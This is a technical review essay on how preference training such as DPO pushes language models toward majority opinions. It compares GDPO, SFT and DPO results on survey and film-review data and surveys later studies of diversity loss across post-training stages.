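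Every output starts with one of six belief tokens. To build a preference pair, Yao and colleagues sampled the chosen belief in proportion to the survey shares and picked the rejected reply at random from the other stances. No person compared the two replies, so the pairs reflect how popular each stance is, without the carelessness or preference for familiar wording that affects real annotators.

The models trained were GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) and Pythia-2.8B (2.8 billion). Both are small and old by current standards. The baselines were SFT, DPO with β = 0.1, and GPT-4o, which was prompted but not trained.

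### How far each method was from the survey

For the United States with Pythia-2.8B, the Jensen–Shannon distances were 0.122 for SFT, 0.352 for DPO and 0.068 for GDPO. To illustrate their size, the last column shows an error that would produce about the same distance on the earlier question about the European Union and climate change, on which 56% of respondents chose "somewhat good job". The calculation assumes natural logarithms.

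| Method | Distance | Similar error on the EU question |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.122 | 10 percentage points move from "somewhat good" to "very good" |
| DPO | 0.352 | "Somewhat good" rises from 56% to about 95% |
| GDPO | 0.068 | 5 percentage points move from "somewhat good" to "very good" |

If the distances use base-2 logarithms, the errors are a little smaller, at 8 points, a rise to 89%, and 4 points.

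Compared with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, DPO worsens the match to the survey much more than GDPO improves it. The SFT model is about a third as far from the survey as the DPO model. The result is therefore stronger evidence against applying DPO to this kind of data than it is for GDPO.

Yao and colleagues also use the EU question to illustrate their finding that GDPO expresses minority opinions on test prompts. Such an example shows that the model can write a critical reply, but checking whether it does so at the right rate requires repeated sampling or the belief probabilities.

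### What the pairs imply for DPO

The best DPO policy for this dataset follows from how Yao and colleagues built the pairs, though they do not derive it. The derivation below assumes that the rejected reply was equally likely to come from any stance other than the chosen one.

Let $s_i$ be the share of the population that holds stance $i$, and let there be $K$ stances. A pair in which $i$ beats $j$ then has probability $s_i/(K-1)$, and a pair in which $j$ beats $i$ has probability $s_j/(K-1)$. Among the pairs that contain both stances, the fraction in which $i$ wins is

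$$\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j} = \sigma(\ln s_i - \ln s_j).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with $\ln s_i$ as the score of stance $i$. Putting that score into the general formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(i) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(i)\,s_i^{1/\beta}.$$

When a synthetic pair starts from a "somewhat good" belief, the rejected opinion is as likely to be the mild criticism as the harsh one. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore holds exactly for these pairs, despite the earlier doubt about applying it to opinions on a scale.

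If supervised fine-tuning has already taught the reference model the right shares, DPO applies them again, and their total exponent is $1+1/\beta$. The table shows how this would change the shares for the EU question, counting "don't know or refused" as a fifth stance.

| Setting | Power applied to the shares | "Somewhat good" | Distance, natural log | Distance, base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 56% | 0 | 0 |
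| DPO, β = 1 | 2 | 81% | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 11 | 99.99% | 0.43 | 0.51 |

Even with β at 1, DPO would take this model further from the survey than the SFT model's measured average of 0.122.

### Comparing the prediction with the result

The measured DPO distance for the United States is 0.352, below the distance the formula predicts for the EU question, which is 0.43 with natural logarithms or 0.51 with base 2. On that question, a distance of 0.352 would correspond to raising the shares to a power of about 3.5 with natural logarithms, or 2.6 with base 2, instead of 11.

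The prediction for other questions depends mostly on how popular the leading answer is. When a model always gives the majority view, its distance from the population depends only on the majority's share $m$, however the rest of the population is divided. The square of that distance is

$$\tfrac12\Big[m\ln\frac{2m}{1+m} + (1-m)\ln 2 + \ln\frac{2}{1+m}\Big].$$

With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the most common view would have a distance of 0.46 if half the population held that view, and 0.352 if about 69% did. With base 2, a distance of 0.352 would require a 77% majority. Unless the American test questions were that one-sided on average, DPO had greatly sharpened the opinions but had not reached its optimum.

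One possible reason is that training stopped too early. Another is that the measure covers only the belief token, while ordinary DPO compares complete outputs. On the EU question with β at 0.1, the odds of the mildly favourable output over the mildly critical one have to rise by a factor of about 4,800. If each output has 50 tokens, the model could achieve this by making every token of the favourable output 9% more probable and every token of the critical one 8% less probable. The probability of the belief token would not have to change. The loss determines the total shift but not how the model divides it between the belief token and the rest of the text, so the distance measured on belief tokens may understate how strongly DPO favours the majority's wording.

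The choice of checkpoint could also matter, since Yao and colleagues report the best one from each run. DPO training starts from its reference model. If that was the SFT baseline, a very early checkpoint would have had a distance close to 0.122, so the reported distance of 0.352 suggests they did not choose DPO's checkpoint for its closeness to the survey.

A single distance can't confirm the exponent of 11, because a model could also reach 0.352 by favouring the wrong answers, and an average over questions doesn't show which way each one moved. A better test would be to train the same model with several values of β and check whether the log-odds between stances shift in proportion to $1/\beta$. The formula also predicts that the least popular views should disappear fastest.

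### The effect of the rejection rule

A different way of choosing the rejected replies would have changed the prediction without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose the developers had drawn the rejected stance in proportion to its popularity among the stances not chosen. The win rate of $i$ over $j$ would then be

$$\frac{1-s_j}{(1-s_i)+(1-s_j)},$$

which is Bradley–Terry with a score of $-\ln(1-s_i)$. Mild approval of the EU would beat mild criticism in 63% of their shared pairs instead of 70%. With an even reference and β at 0.1, the best DPO policy would prefer mild approval by about 240 to 1 instead of 4,800 to 1. Popular stances do less well under this rule because they also turn up more often as the rejected reply.

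The size of the bias in this experiment thus depends partly on the dataset's design. Its direction is the same under both of these rules, since each gives a more popular stance a higher score. But the result of 0.352 does not carry over directly to datasets in which annotators compare two model-written answers.

### Reward margins for majority and minority beliefs

Yao and colleagues tracked the reward margins of majority and minority pairs during training. Under DPO, the margins favoured the majority and were negative for minority pairs. Yao and colleagues list better learning of minority preferences as the first of GDPO's benefits.

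The pair-construction formula implies that, at the DPO optimum, the margin of stance $i$ over stance $j$ is $\ln(s_i/s_j)$, whatever β is. On the EU question, the margin would average 1.82 for pairs in which "somewhat good" is the chosen answer and −0.62 for those in which "very bad" is. For "somewhat bad", it would average 0.76, even though only 24% of people hold that view, because three of the four other stances are less popular still. As in the two-answer case, a policy that matches the survey exactly can have the same margins, so the belief distances are better evidence of bias.

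A positive GDPO margin on a "very bad job" pair means that the model has learned to write harsh criticism after predicting a harsh belief, but it does not measure how often the model predicts that belief. DPO's margin on the same pair, by contrast, reflects how likely the harsh output is overall.

### Which part of GDPO does the work

When Yao and colleagues trained models with each half of the GDPO loss alone, only the calibration loss brought the probabilities of the beliefs much closer to the survey. The preference loss does not compare beliefs, so it can affect their probabilities only indirectly, through shared parameters.

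The calibration loss also gives GDPO the exact survey shares, which SFT has to estimate from the beliefs in its examples. The shares in a random sample of 30 people from the EU distribution would typically be about 0.12 from the true ones, using natural logarithms, and a model that learned such a sample perfectly would do no better than the SFT baseline. Some of GDPO's lead over SFT may therefore come from more precise targets. A fairer baseline would be SFT trained on the exact shares with no preference loss, which the calibration-only run comes close to.

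DPO never receives the shares directly, but the pairs in this dataset determine them. The fitted scores are the logarithms of the shares, so exponentiating them gives back the survey distribution ($e^{\ln s_i}=s_i$). This distribution is the optimal policy for both plain preference matching and Soft Preference Learning with α at 1 and β at 0, so either method could in principle have reached the target from the same pairs that DPO used. Without one of these methods as a baseline, the experiment can't separate the benefit of predicting beliefs from the benefit of removing the exponent $1/\beta$.

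The comparison with GPT-4o tests a different ability, because GPT-4o had no training on the three countries' shares. Its answers depend on what it already knew and on how the prompt asked for an opinion. Other work has found that GPT-4 can state a group's percentages fairly well but puts far too much probability on one option when it answers. A gap between GPT-4o and a small model trained on the survey is weak evidence of how either would do with the other's information.

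*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) groups GDPO with methods that generally rely on identifying groups explicitly, which is difficult when developers have no group labels. The paper's own method instead infers the population's distribution from pairwise comparisons.

### Whether the test questions were new

GPT-3.5 paraphrased the survey items, so randomly splitting the dialogues could put different wordings of the same question in the training and test data. Yao and colleagues do not say that they split the data by survey question. If they did not, the test partly measures whether a model can reproduce a memorised survey result when the question is reworded. The test would still fairly compare how SFT, DPO and GDPO store the proportions, and the damage from DPO would be just as real, but it would not show that GDPO can predict opinion on new questions. Wu and Bodhwani recommend holding out whole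 questions or groups for this reason, and controlling for overlap between related surveys.

In a later study, *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) did divide GlobalOpinionQA by question, with 853 questions for training, 123 for development and 238 for testing. They compared GDPO with several other methods on Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters. The task was to predict how people would answer, and each result is an average over three runs.

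Their method, Belief-Grouped Policy Optimization (BGPO), has the model list the beliefs behind people's answers, estimate how common each belief is and predict how its holders would choose. Another baseline was GRPO with a reward for matching one person's answer exactly. The table gives Jensen–Shannon *divergence*, the square of the distance that Yao and colleagues report. The "by country" figure is the average across countries, and the "pooled" figure compares the overall prediction with everyone's answers combined.

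| Method | 2B, by country | 2B, pooled | 4B, by country | 4B, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.097 | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.087 |
| SFT | 0.084 | 0.068 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| GDPO | 0.078 | 0.061 | 0.065 | 0.049 |
| GRPO, exact match | 0.139 | 0.124 | 0.235 | 0.225 |
| BGPO | 0.052 | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.031 |

GDPO clearly beat SFT on the American data, but here it was slightly better with the smaller model and slightly worse with the larger one. BGPO did best throughout, but it generated far more text during training, up to about 13,600 tokens per question at each step, compared with about 4,100 for baselines that sampled eight responses.

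After taking square roots, GDPO's average distance by country is at most 0.28 for the smaller model and 0.26 for the larger. Yao and colleagues reported a much lower figure, 0.068, even though they used an older model, Pythia-2.8B. The choice of logarithm could account for only a factor of 1.2. The gap is what one would expect if the earlier test had repeated its training questions, but it does not prove this, because the studies also differ in their countries, prompts and training.

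Li and colleagues also measured how much each method gained from knowing a person's country, as a share of the possible benefit. GDPO gained about −1% with the smaller model and 4% with the larger, so its separate predictions for each country were hardly more useful than one prediction for everyone. BGPO gained 3% and 13%. On unseen questions, learning how countries differ seems much harder than learning roughly how people in general will answer.

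That study reports no DPO results, but its GRPO result shows a similar concentration. With an exact-match reward, the best policy always gives the most common answer. GRPO left both models further from the survey than before training, and the error was worse with the larger model.

### A reuse with a majority target

Wang and colleagues match the original set-up more closely in their study of A-IPO, which infers a user's intent from the prompt. They used GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, set β to 0.1 and included DPO and GDPO. They also started from the American part of GlobalOpinionQA and used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite the options as conversational replies.

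But they always mark the most popular option as chosen, which removes the conflict that GDPO is supposed to handle. On the EU question, the views of the other 44% would appear only as rejected replies.

Unsurprisingly, GDPO and DPO performed similarly. When GPT-4 compared the models' replies with reference replies, it preferred those from GPT-2 Large 49.3% of the time after GDPO training and 48.8% after DPO. For Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 45.3% and 44.2%. On a score for identifying the intended opinion, GDPO did better than DPO with GPT-2 Large (85.1% to 83.2%) but slightly worse with Pythia-2.8B (67.6% to 68.3%). Wang and colleagues did not measure the distance between the models' opinions and those in the survey.

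Their training and test questions may also overlap. The dataset contains 4,960 examples, but GlobalOpinionQA has only 2,556 questions, so many questions must appear more than once. If the dataset was split by example, some of these repeated questions would be in both sets.

Neither reuse repeats the central comparison, because Li and colleagues measured the distance from the survey without training a DPO model, and Wang and colleagues trained one without measuring that distance. A replication would need to train models with DPO, SFT and GDPO on the same pairs, hold out whole questions, and count the opinions in the written replies separately from the belief tokens.

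## Experiments on real reviews

In their second experiment, Yao and colleagues used Amazon reviews of 692 films. They built a prompt from the data on each film and treated the star rating as the belief. The model predicts a rating from one to five and then writes a matching review. Its target is the share of the film's reviewers who gave each rating.

DPO, with β at 0.1, again failed to match the target shares. GDPO, which trains the ratings directly on those shares, narrowed the gap as training went on, and Yao and colleagues report that it outperformed existing methods. GDPO also did better than DPO in the survey experiment.

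They kept two of their measures: the Jensen–Shannon distance between predicted and actual ratings, and belief-preference consistency, which here measures whether a review's text fits its rating. They dropped class-belief consistency, which compares a belief token with a written description, because a star rating needs no description. They also dropped response similarity because reviewers' styles vary widely.

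The judge in the consistency check inferred the correct rating from a review's text only 70% of the time. Merging the five ratings into three classes raised its accuracy to 88%, so Yao and colleagues used three. A model whose reviews fit their ratings as well as human reviews do would therefore score about 0.88 instead of 1. The three classes also hide some errors. If four and five stars share a class, a model can write the same glowing text after either rating without lowering its score.

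### How the film pairs differ from the survey pairs

For the films, Yao and colleagues drew the rejected review from reviews that gave the same film a different rating. If each of those reviews was equally likely to be drawn, the pairs follow the alternative rejection rule worked out for the survey data, under which common answers are also rejected more often. A rating given by a share $s_i$ of reviewers then scores $-\ln(1-s_i)$ instead of $\ln s_i$, and the odds that it beats rating $j$ are $(1-s_j)/(1-s_i)$.

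If 60% of reviewers gave a film five stars and 10% gave it one, the film rule sets the odds of five stars beating one star at $0.9/0.4 = 2.25$, while the survey rule would set them at 6. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives both ratings equal probability, the best DPO policy would make five stars about 3,300 times as likely as one star under the film rule and 60 million times as likely under the survey rule.

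The table below completes the example with 17% for four stars, 8% for three and 5% for two, on the assumption that the reference model already gives the ratings in these proportions.

| β | Five stars, film rule | Five stars, survey rule | One star, film rule | One star, survey rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 88% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 97% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 99.97% | 99.9999% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 360 million |

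At the β that Yao and colleagues used, the weaker preference makes no practical difference. Both rules produce a model that gives five stars nearly every time, with a Jensen–Shannon distance of about 0.40 (using natural logarithms) from the reviewers' ratings.

The film rule also barely separates uncommon ratings. One star is twice as common as two stars in this example, but it is preferred in pairs containing both by odds of only 1.06. DPO would learn that five stars is preferred to every other rating, but very little about the order of the rest.

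This matters for preference matching, which could recover the exact shares from the survey pairs. On the film pairs, it would give five stars 36% of the time and one star 16%, under-representing the majority. A developer who knew how the pairs were made could still recover the shares from the fitted scores $r_i$, using

$$s_i = 1-(K-1)\,\frac{e^{-r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j}},$$

where $K$ is the number of ratings. Without that knowledge, the same scores are consistent with more than one population.

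These calculations treat all reviews that share a rating as a single answer. But real reviews are all different, so DPO has to learn from the text what five-star reviews have in common, and a trained model could fall well short of these figures.

### Reviewers and viewers

Most people who watch a film never review it, and those who do are an unusual group. *The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2020) examined more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms, including Amazon. On most platforms, the majority of ratings were at the top of the scale, some were at the bottom and fewer were in the middle, a pattern researchers call J-shaped.

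One cause is that people with strong opinions are more likely to post reviews. If viewers who would give one or five stars were four times as likely to post as other viewers, the reviews in the example would come from an audience in which only 32% would give five stars and 36%, the largest group, would give four. A model that matched the reviewers perfectly would have a total variation distance of 0.33 from the viewers.

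Ratings are also skewed because people mostly buy things they expect to like, so buyers are not a cross-section of the public. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) summarises work by Hu and colleagues (2017), who call this acquisition bias and separate it from the under-reporting of moderate experiences. According to *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters*, under-reporting explains why ratings gather at both ends of the scale, and acquisition bias explains why far more of them are at the top.

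The direction of the error is harder to predict than its existence. Columbia Business School's summary of the 280-million-review study reports that people with favourable opinions were much more likely to post than people with negative or moderate ones. But *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (2016) found that unprompted reviews were harsher, averaging 3.88 stars, compared with 4.3 for reviews prompted by email. Ratings in the unprompted reviews also fell over time, while those in the prompted reviews stayed steady, so the target for a product would depend partly on when someone collected the data.

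Schoenmueller and colleagues found that how extreme a platform's ratings are depends on how selective customers are about what they review. People who review nearly everything they buy seem more representative. A developer could therefore give their ratings more weight when setting GDPO's target, much as pollsters weight survey answers.

A star rating may also be unrelated to the film. Yao and colleagues include a one-star review about a faulty disc among their examples. If a tenth of a film's reviews were complaints of this kind, a perfectly calibrated model would give one star a tenth of the time, and those ratings would not represent anybody's opinion of the film. None of this affects the comparison between DPO and GDPO, because both learn from the same reviews, but it limits what we can infer about public opinion from a small distance.

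### Book reviews written by models

Other researchers have compared finished models' reviews with human ones. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2024) uses the term *generative monoculture* for model output that is less varied than the human-written data available for the same task. The tested models are now several generations old, but the study is useful because it includes versions of one model at different stages of training.

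The researchers selected 742 books from the review site Goodreads and sampled ten reviews of each, all between 300 and 700 words long. Each model then wrote up to ten reviews per book when asked for a "personalized review". A classifier labelled every review as positive or negative, and the researchers averaged the labels for each book. With at most ten reviews, a book's average can exceed 0.95 only if all of them are positive.

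The table gives the share of books in that position. The last column gives the highest overall share of positive reviews consistent with that figure, which is its tenth root.

| Who wrote the reviews | Tuning | Books with only positive reviews | Positive reviews overall, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodreads users | – | 2.8% | 70% |
| Llama-2-13b | none | 5.9% | 75% |
| Vicuna-13b | SFT | 44.7% | 92% |
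| Llama-2-13b-chat | SFT, then RLHF | 82.1% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | proprietary | 100% | 100% |

The untuned model was about as positive as the human reviewers. The tuned models were much more positive, although counting the books whose reviews were all positive makes the difference look larger than it is for individual reviews. The classifier also adds some uncertainty, because its published accuracy of 91.3% is for single sentences, and a 500-word review often contains both praise and criticism.

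Wu and colleagues conclude that RLHF harms diversity the most, and suggest that it teaches models to write positively because people prefer positive text. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because Llama-2-chat and Vicuna both started from Llama-2 but learned from different examples, and Llama-2-chat went through its own supervised fine-tuning before RLHF. Vicuna was trained on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, so it may have picked up habits that ChatGPT got from RLHF. A clean test would measure Llama-2-chat immediately before and after its preference training. The study does show a large change somewhere in tuning, including in Vicuna, which had no preference training of its own.

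The results also differ from what majority-view bias would produce, which is mostly negative reviews of books that most readers disliked. The sample included such books, since the human averages ranged from zero to one, yet every GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 review was positive. This looks more like a general preference for positive text. Preference training could produce it if annotators usually favoured the more positive of two answers and the reward model extended that pattern to book reviews. The study contains no preference pairs with which to check this.

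Changing how the models generated text helped only a little. When Llama-2-chat wrote as one of ten celebrities, such as Margaret Atwood or Trevor Noah, the share of books with only positive reviews fell from 82.1% to 58.1%. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the share stayed at 98.9% and 97.6%. When the sampling temperature was raised to 1.5, with no limit on improbable tokens, only 51% of Llama-2-chat's reviews were fluent enough to keep.

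The models also used a narrower vocabulary. The human reviews contained 85,334 different words, while Llama-2-chat's contained 18,900 to 33,908, depending on the sampling settings. Length could explain some of this gap, because longer texts contain more different words and the models were limited to 500 tokens per review.

Later studies of reviews found more mixed results. *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* (2026) compared human reviews with two sets written by models, labelled user-centric and platform-centric. The platform-centric reviews had a much smaller vocabulary than the other two sets. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* compared 300 model-written reviews of ten books with 300 human ones. The models' reviews resembled one another more than the human reviews did, but sentiment and star ratings varied by model, with GPT-4.1 the most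 favourable and Gemini 2.5 the least.

How much information the model has about a customer's experience seems to matter a good deal. *CrowdLLM* (2025) gave models information about Amazon products and asked for ratings. The ratings varied too little, even with a higher temperature or with instructions to imitate different users. In *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), by contrast, simulated buyers rated 120 products after receiving the text of real reviews without the star ratings. Their ratings reproduced the J shape. The average was 3.96 with Qwen3-235B and 3.86 with DeepSeek-V3.2, compared with 4.20 for the real reviews.

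The Wasserstein distances, 0.25 and 0.34 stars, are almost the same as the gaps between those averages, so nearly all the error was towards harsher ratings. A model that writes only praise when given just a title may still be able to express disappointment when the prompt includes a reason for it.

### Shifts in topic after post-training

Positive and negative labels show little about which ideas disappear. Peter and colleagues followed up the work on generative monoculture by measuring how post-training changed the topics models raised when asked for solutions to climate change. They sampled 50 answers from every model to each of 64 wordings of the request. They then used a statistical model to estimate the effect of post-training on each topic, accounting for differences between model families and wordings.

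Renewable energy gained the most, with log-odds 3.8 higher in the larger post-trained models than in the small untuned ones. Peter and colleagues describe it as almost 45 times more likely to appear, but that figure is the increase in the odds, not the probability. For example, a topic that appeared in 20% of the untuned models' answers would appear in 92% of the post-trained models' answers. Nuclear energy, social and political approaches, and alternative economic systems all became less common after post-training.

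A second test, on homelessness and poverty, found a similar narrowing. The average distance in meaning between the keywords in a model's answers fell from 0.71 to 0.59. Universal basic income gained 3.3 in log-odds and retraining for work gained 2.4, while reform of landlords' practices lost 3.1 and pension reform lost 3.3. A loss of 3.1 would take a topic from 20% of answers to about 1%. This test compared small untuned models with large post-trained ones, so the figures combine the effects of training and size.

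The prompts may explain some of the concentration. Many were requests for the "best" or "most promising" approach in a single sentence, and naming the same approach every time is a reasonable response. Peter and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous words to see which meanings the models favoured. Asking for several approaches would show whether the models could no longer produce the missing topics or only no longer ranked them first.

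Peter and colleagues attribute the shifts to post-training as a whole, which in the models they used typically combines instruction tuning, supervised fine-tuning and preference training. One remedy they tried, asking a model to brainstorm before answering, recovered some of the variety. ClimateGPT, a model trained for climate questions, stayed closer to the untuned models' mix of topics, but it also rarely mentioned alternative economic systems.

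## Whether the effect appears in larger and later models

Larger and later models still lose variety in post-training, the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On survey questions, tuned models with 8 to 14 billion parameters match people's answers much less closely than their untuned versions do. In fiction, the gap in variety between tuned and untuned models grows with model size. It is less clear that preference training is the main cause. In Olmo 3, an open model with a public checkpoint for every training stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) removed more variety than direct preference optimisation (DPO) did.

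### Survey answers before and after tuning

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that some tuned models put nearly all their probability on a single option in OpinionQA, their collection of Pew survey questions. A year later, Meister and colleagues found that GPT-4's option probabilities were further from real groups' answers than equal probabilities for every option would have been. Neither result shows how the same model would have answered before tuning.

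In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for three newer models. They gave each version 1,000 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, read its probability for every valid answer, and rescaled the probabilities to add up to one. The table gives the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the survey. The last column shows the untuned models after fine-tuning with the team's own method, which uses tasks with many valid answers.

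| Model | Untuned | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Always giving the majority answer to the earlier question on the EU and climate change produces a divergence of 0.184 or 0.265, depending on the base of the logarithm. On average, the tuned Gemma and Qwen models diverged from the surveys by more than either figure. Across seven datasets and three models, the tuned version did worse in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was tuned Llama, which did better on an artificial task about drawing from an urn.

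Rescaling hides the fact that the untuned models put only about half their probability on valid answers. In use, they would therefore often produce something other than an answer to the question.

In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of tuning depends on how much people disagree. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets, including opinion polls, moral dilemmas and economic choices, and they tested 45 models with up to 405 billion parameters. A model scores 100 if it matches the distribution of human answers exactly and 0 if it does no better than an even spread across the options. They had both untuned and tuned versions of 13 models.

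Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and became a loss at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, where 1 means that people chose every option equally often. With two options, the loss begins once the split is closer than about 76/24. The EU question, at 0.75, is just below the entropy threshold, in the range where tuning still helps on average.

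However, Hu and colleagues read option probabilities from the untuned models and asked the tuned ones to state percentages, which gave the tuned models much better scores. The study therefore probably understates how concentrated the tuned models' own answers are. Their statistical analysis split the effect of tuning into a gain of 6.46 points, which they attribute to better instruction-following, and a loss of 1.74 points from lower entropy.

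### The effect of size

Larger models predict people's answers better, and SimBench scores rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Tuning raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 13.3 to 27.6, while the tuned 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored −21.4, far worse than predicting an even spread of answers. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Letting it reason before answering lowered its score slightly, to 39.5.

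But a model that is better at predicting a range of answers may still not produce that range. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked models for stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model labelled each story on eight attributes, such as genre and location, and the team used the entropy of the labels to measure variety. As size increased, entropy rose in the untuned models and fell in the tuned ones, both for Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and for Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). Asking for several stories in one reply narrowed the gap between tuned and untuned models but did not close it. With this prompt, the tuned Llama models' variety stayed roughly constant as size increased, instead of falling.

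*Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang and colleagues, also reports very similar outputs from tuned models of many families and sizes. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) cite it in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*. The setting of a story is not an opinion, so these results don't show how fast minority views disappear as models grow, but they make it unlikely that size alone will solve the problem.

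### Which stage of training is responsible

The tuned models that companies release have usually been through several stages of training, so a before-and-after comparison shows only the combined effect. Karouzos and colleagues measured the effect of each stage using the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Its Think and Instruct versions both went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning (RL), but on different data. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and used embeddings to measure diversity as the average distance in meaning between the answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the untuned model's diversity.

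| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think's SFT data consisted of 2.3 million worked answers from only two teacher models, and SFT left little variety for DPO to remove. Instruct was trained on a wider range of sources, and DPO removed 23 of its remaining 62 points, more than a third.

The Instruct row also hides an increase in diversity. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had kept 38% of the original diversity, and raised this to 62%. One round of SFT therefore reduced diversity and the next restored some of it, which is hard to explain if SFT has a fixed effect regardless of its examples. This fits the theory that SFT reproduces the proportions in its examples, since a model that closely imitates two teachers will have about as little diversity as they do.

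Some of the lost diversity was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% remained on a programming test. A third set of Olmo models, trained by RL directly from the untuned model, kept 93% of the diversity but was much less accurate. These models solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

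Sorensen and colleagues provide a more controlled test of the data's role. Their method is a form of SFT in which the model sees a task description followed by several answers in random order, and learns only from the answers. They averaged the divergence from the target distributions over all three models and the test datasets:

| Training | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Untuned models | 0.083 |
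| 3,900 sequences testing knowledge and skills | 0.111 |
| 3,900 sequences with varied answers | 0.086 |
| 38,800 sequences with varied answers | 0.069 |
| Instruction-tuned models | 0.228 |

With the same method and number of sequences, one kind of data clearly worsened the match and the other barely changed it. Applying the full set to the instruction-tuned models also brought them to 0.069, so they could still spread their answers after tuning.

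Springer and colleagues found in their own training runs that more SFT examples led to less varied stories. They argue that SFT changes both how a model answers and which subjects it chooses, and that the second change is usually unwanted. Their method adds topic labels to documents during the first phase of training, then stops SFT from changing how the model chooses those labels. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the tuned and untuned models. Like GDPO, the method separates choosing what to express from writing it, but it preserves the range of the original training text instead of matching a survey.

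The format of the prompt seems to matter less than the training. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning first, accuracy fell but variety did not return. They also cite Yun and colleagues, who link lost diversity to chat templates, which mark where each speaker's turn begins in a model's input. But templates are unlikely to explain all of the loss. Sorensen and colleagues tested how well models adapt to examples, such as one person's earlier survey answers. They tried a plain prompt and two chat-style prompts on each tuned model and kept the best result. The tuned models were still significantly less accurate than the untuned ones in 35 of 76 comparisons, and more accurate in only seven.

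### Wording, meaning and opinion

A model can use more varied words while the content of its answers becomes more alike. In stories by Olmo 3 Think, a measure of variety in wording rose from 0.23 before tuning to 0.80 afterwards, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Repetition can also move from one phrase to another. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* that banning the names models used most led the models to repeat other names.

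Opinions also need a separate measure, because embeddings often place opposite opinions on the same subject close together. On prompts from PRISM, which often concern values, the distance in meaning between Think's answers fell by 78%, but this is not an estimate of how many opinions disappeared. A classifier that compared pairs of Think's answers still found more contradictions than agreements, while for Instruct it found more agreements. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think's contradictions came from different points of view or from incoherence.

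In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the values in people's preferred answers with those in models' answers. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using 60 everyday prompts such as requests for travel advice or help with writing. For each prompt, people chose among a balanced answer, two that leaned towards opposite values, and a standard reply from Llama. The main analysis contrasted traditional and religious values with secular ones, and security with self-expression. The team then had 21 models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to place those answers on the same scales.

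People's preferences centred on the balanced answers and spread widely in every direction. In English, the models' answers fell almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. Higher sampling temperatures did not reliably widen the range. This narrow range is not majority-view bias in the strict sense, because the view the models favoured was not the most common one. The study includes no untuned versions of the models, so it cannot show which stage of training produced the skew.

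### When the candidate answers are too similar

The same narrowness affects the next round of preference training, because developers usually ask people to compare answers that models have written. Across the 21 models, a set of four answers contained a traditional one only 15% of the time and one that emphasised security 30% of the time. When the researchers asked for four answers with diverse values in a single request, these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

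They then tested whether models could learn each of the four values from such data. GPT-4o labelled the data by choosing the answer that better fitted a given value, and they used these labels to train Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters using SFT, DPO and GRPO. With ordinary candidates, the trained models expressed the value better than the original models about half the time, which is close to chance. With varied candidates, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged the results, but it labelled and judged for both kinds of candidates, so its errors are unlikely to explain the difference.

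DPO can fail to learn a minority view even when every label supports it, because the two answers in each pair hardly differ on the point at issue. Methods that change the loss would not fix this, because they can only use the answers that have been collected.

Zhang and colleagues used the varied-candidate approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can estimate how opinion splits on a single prompt, although groups that small will often miss rare views.

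### Training a model for each group

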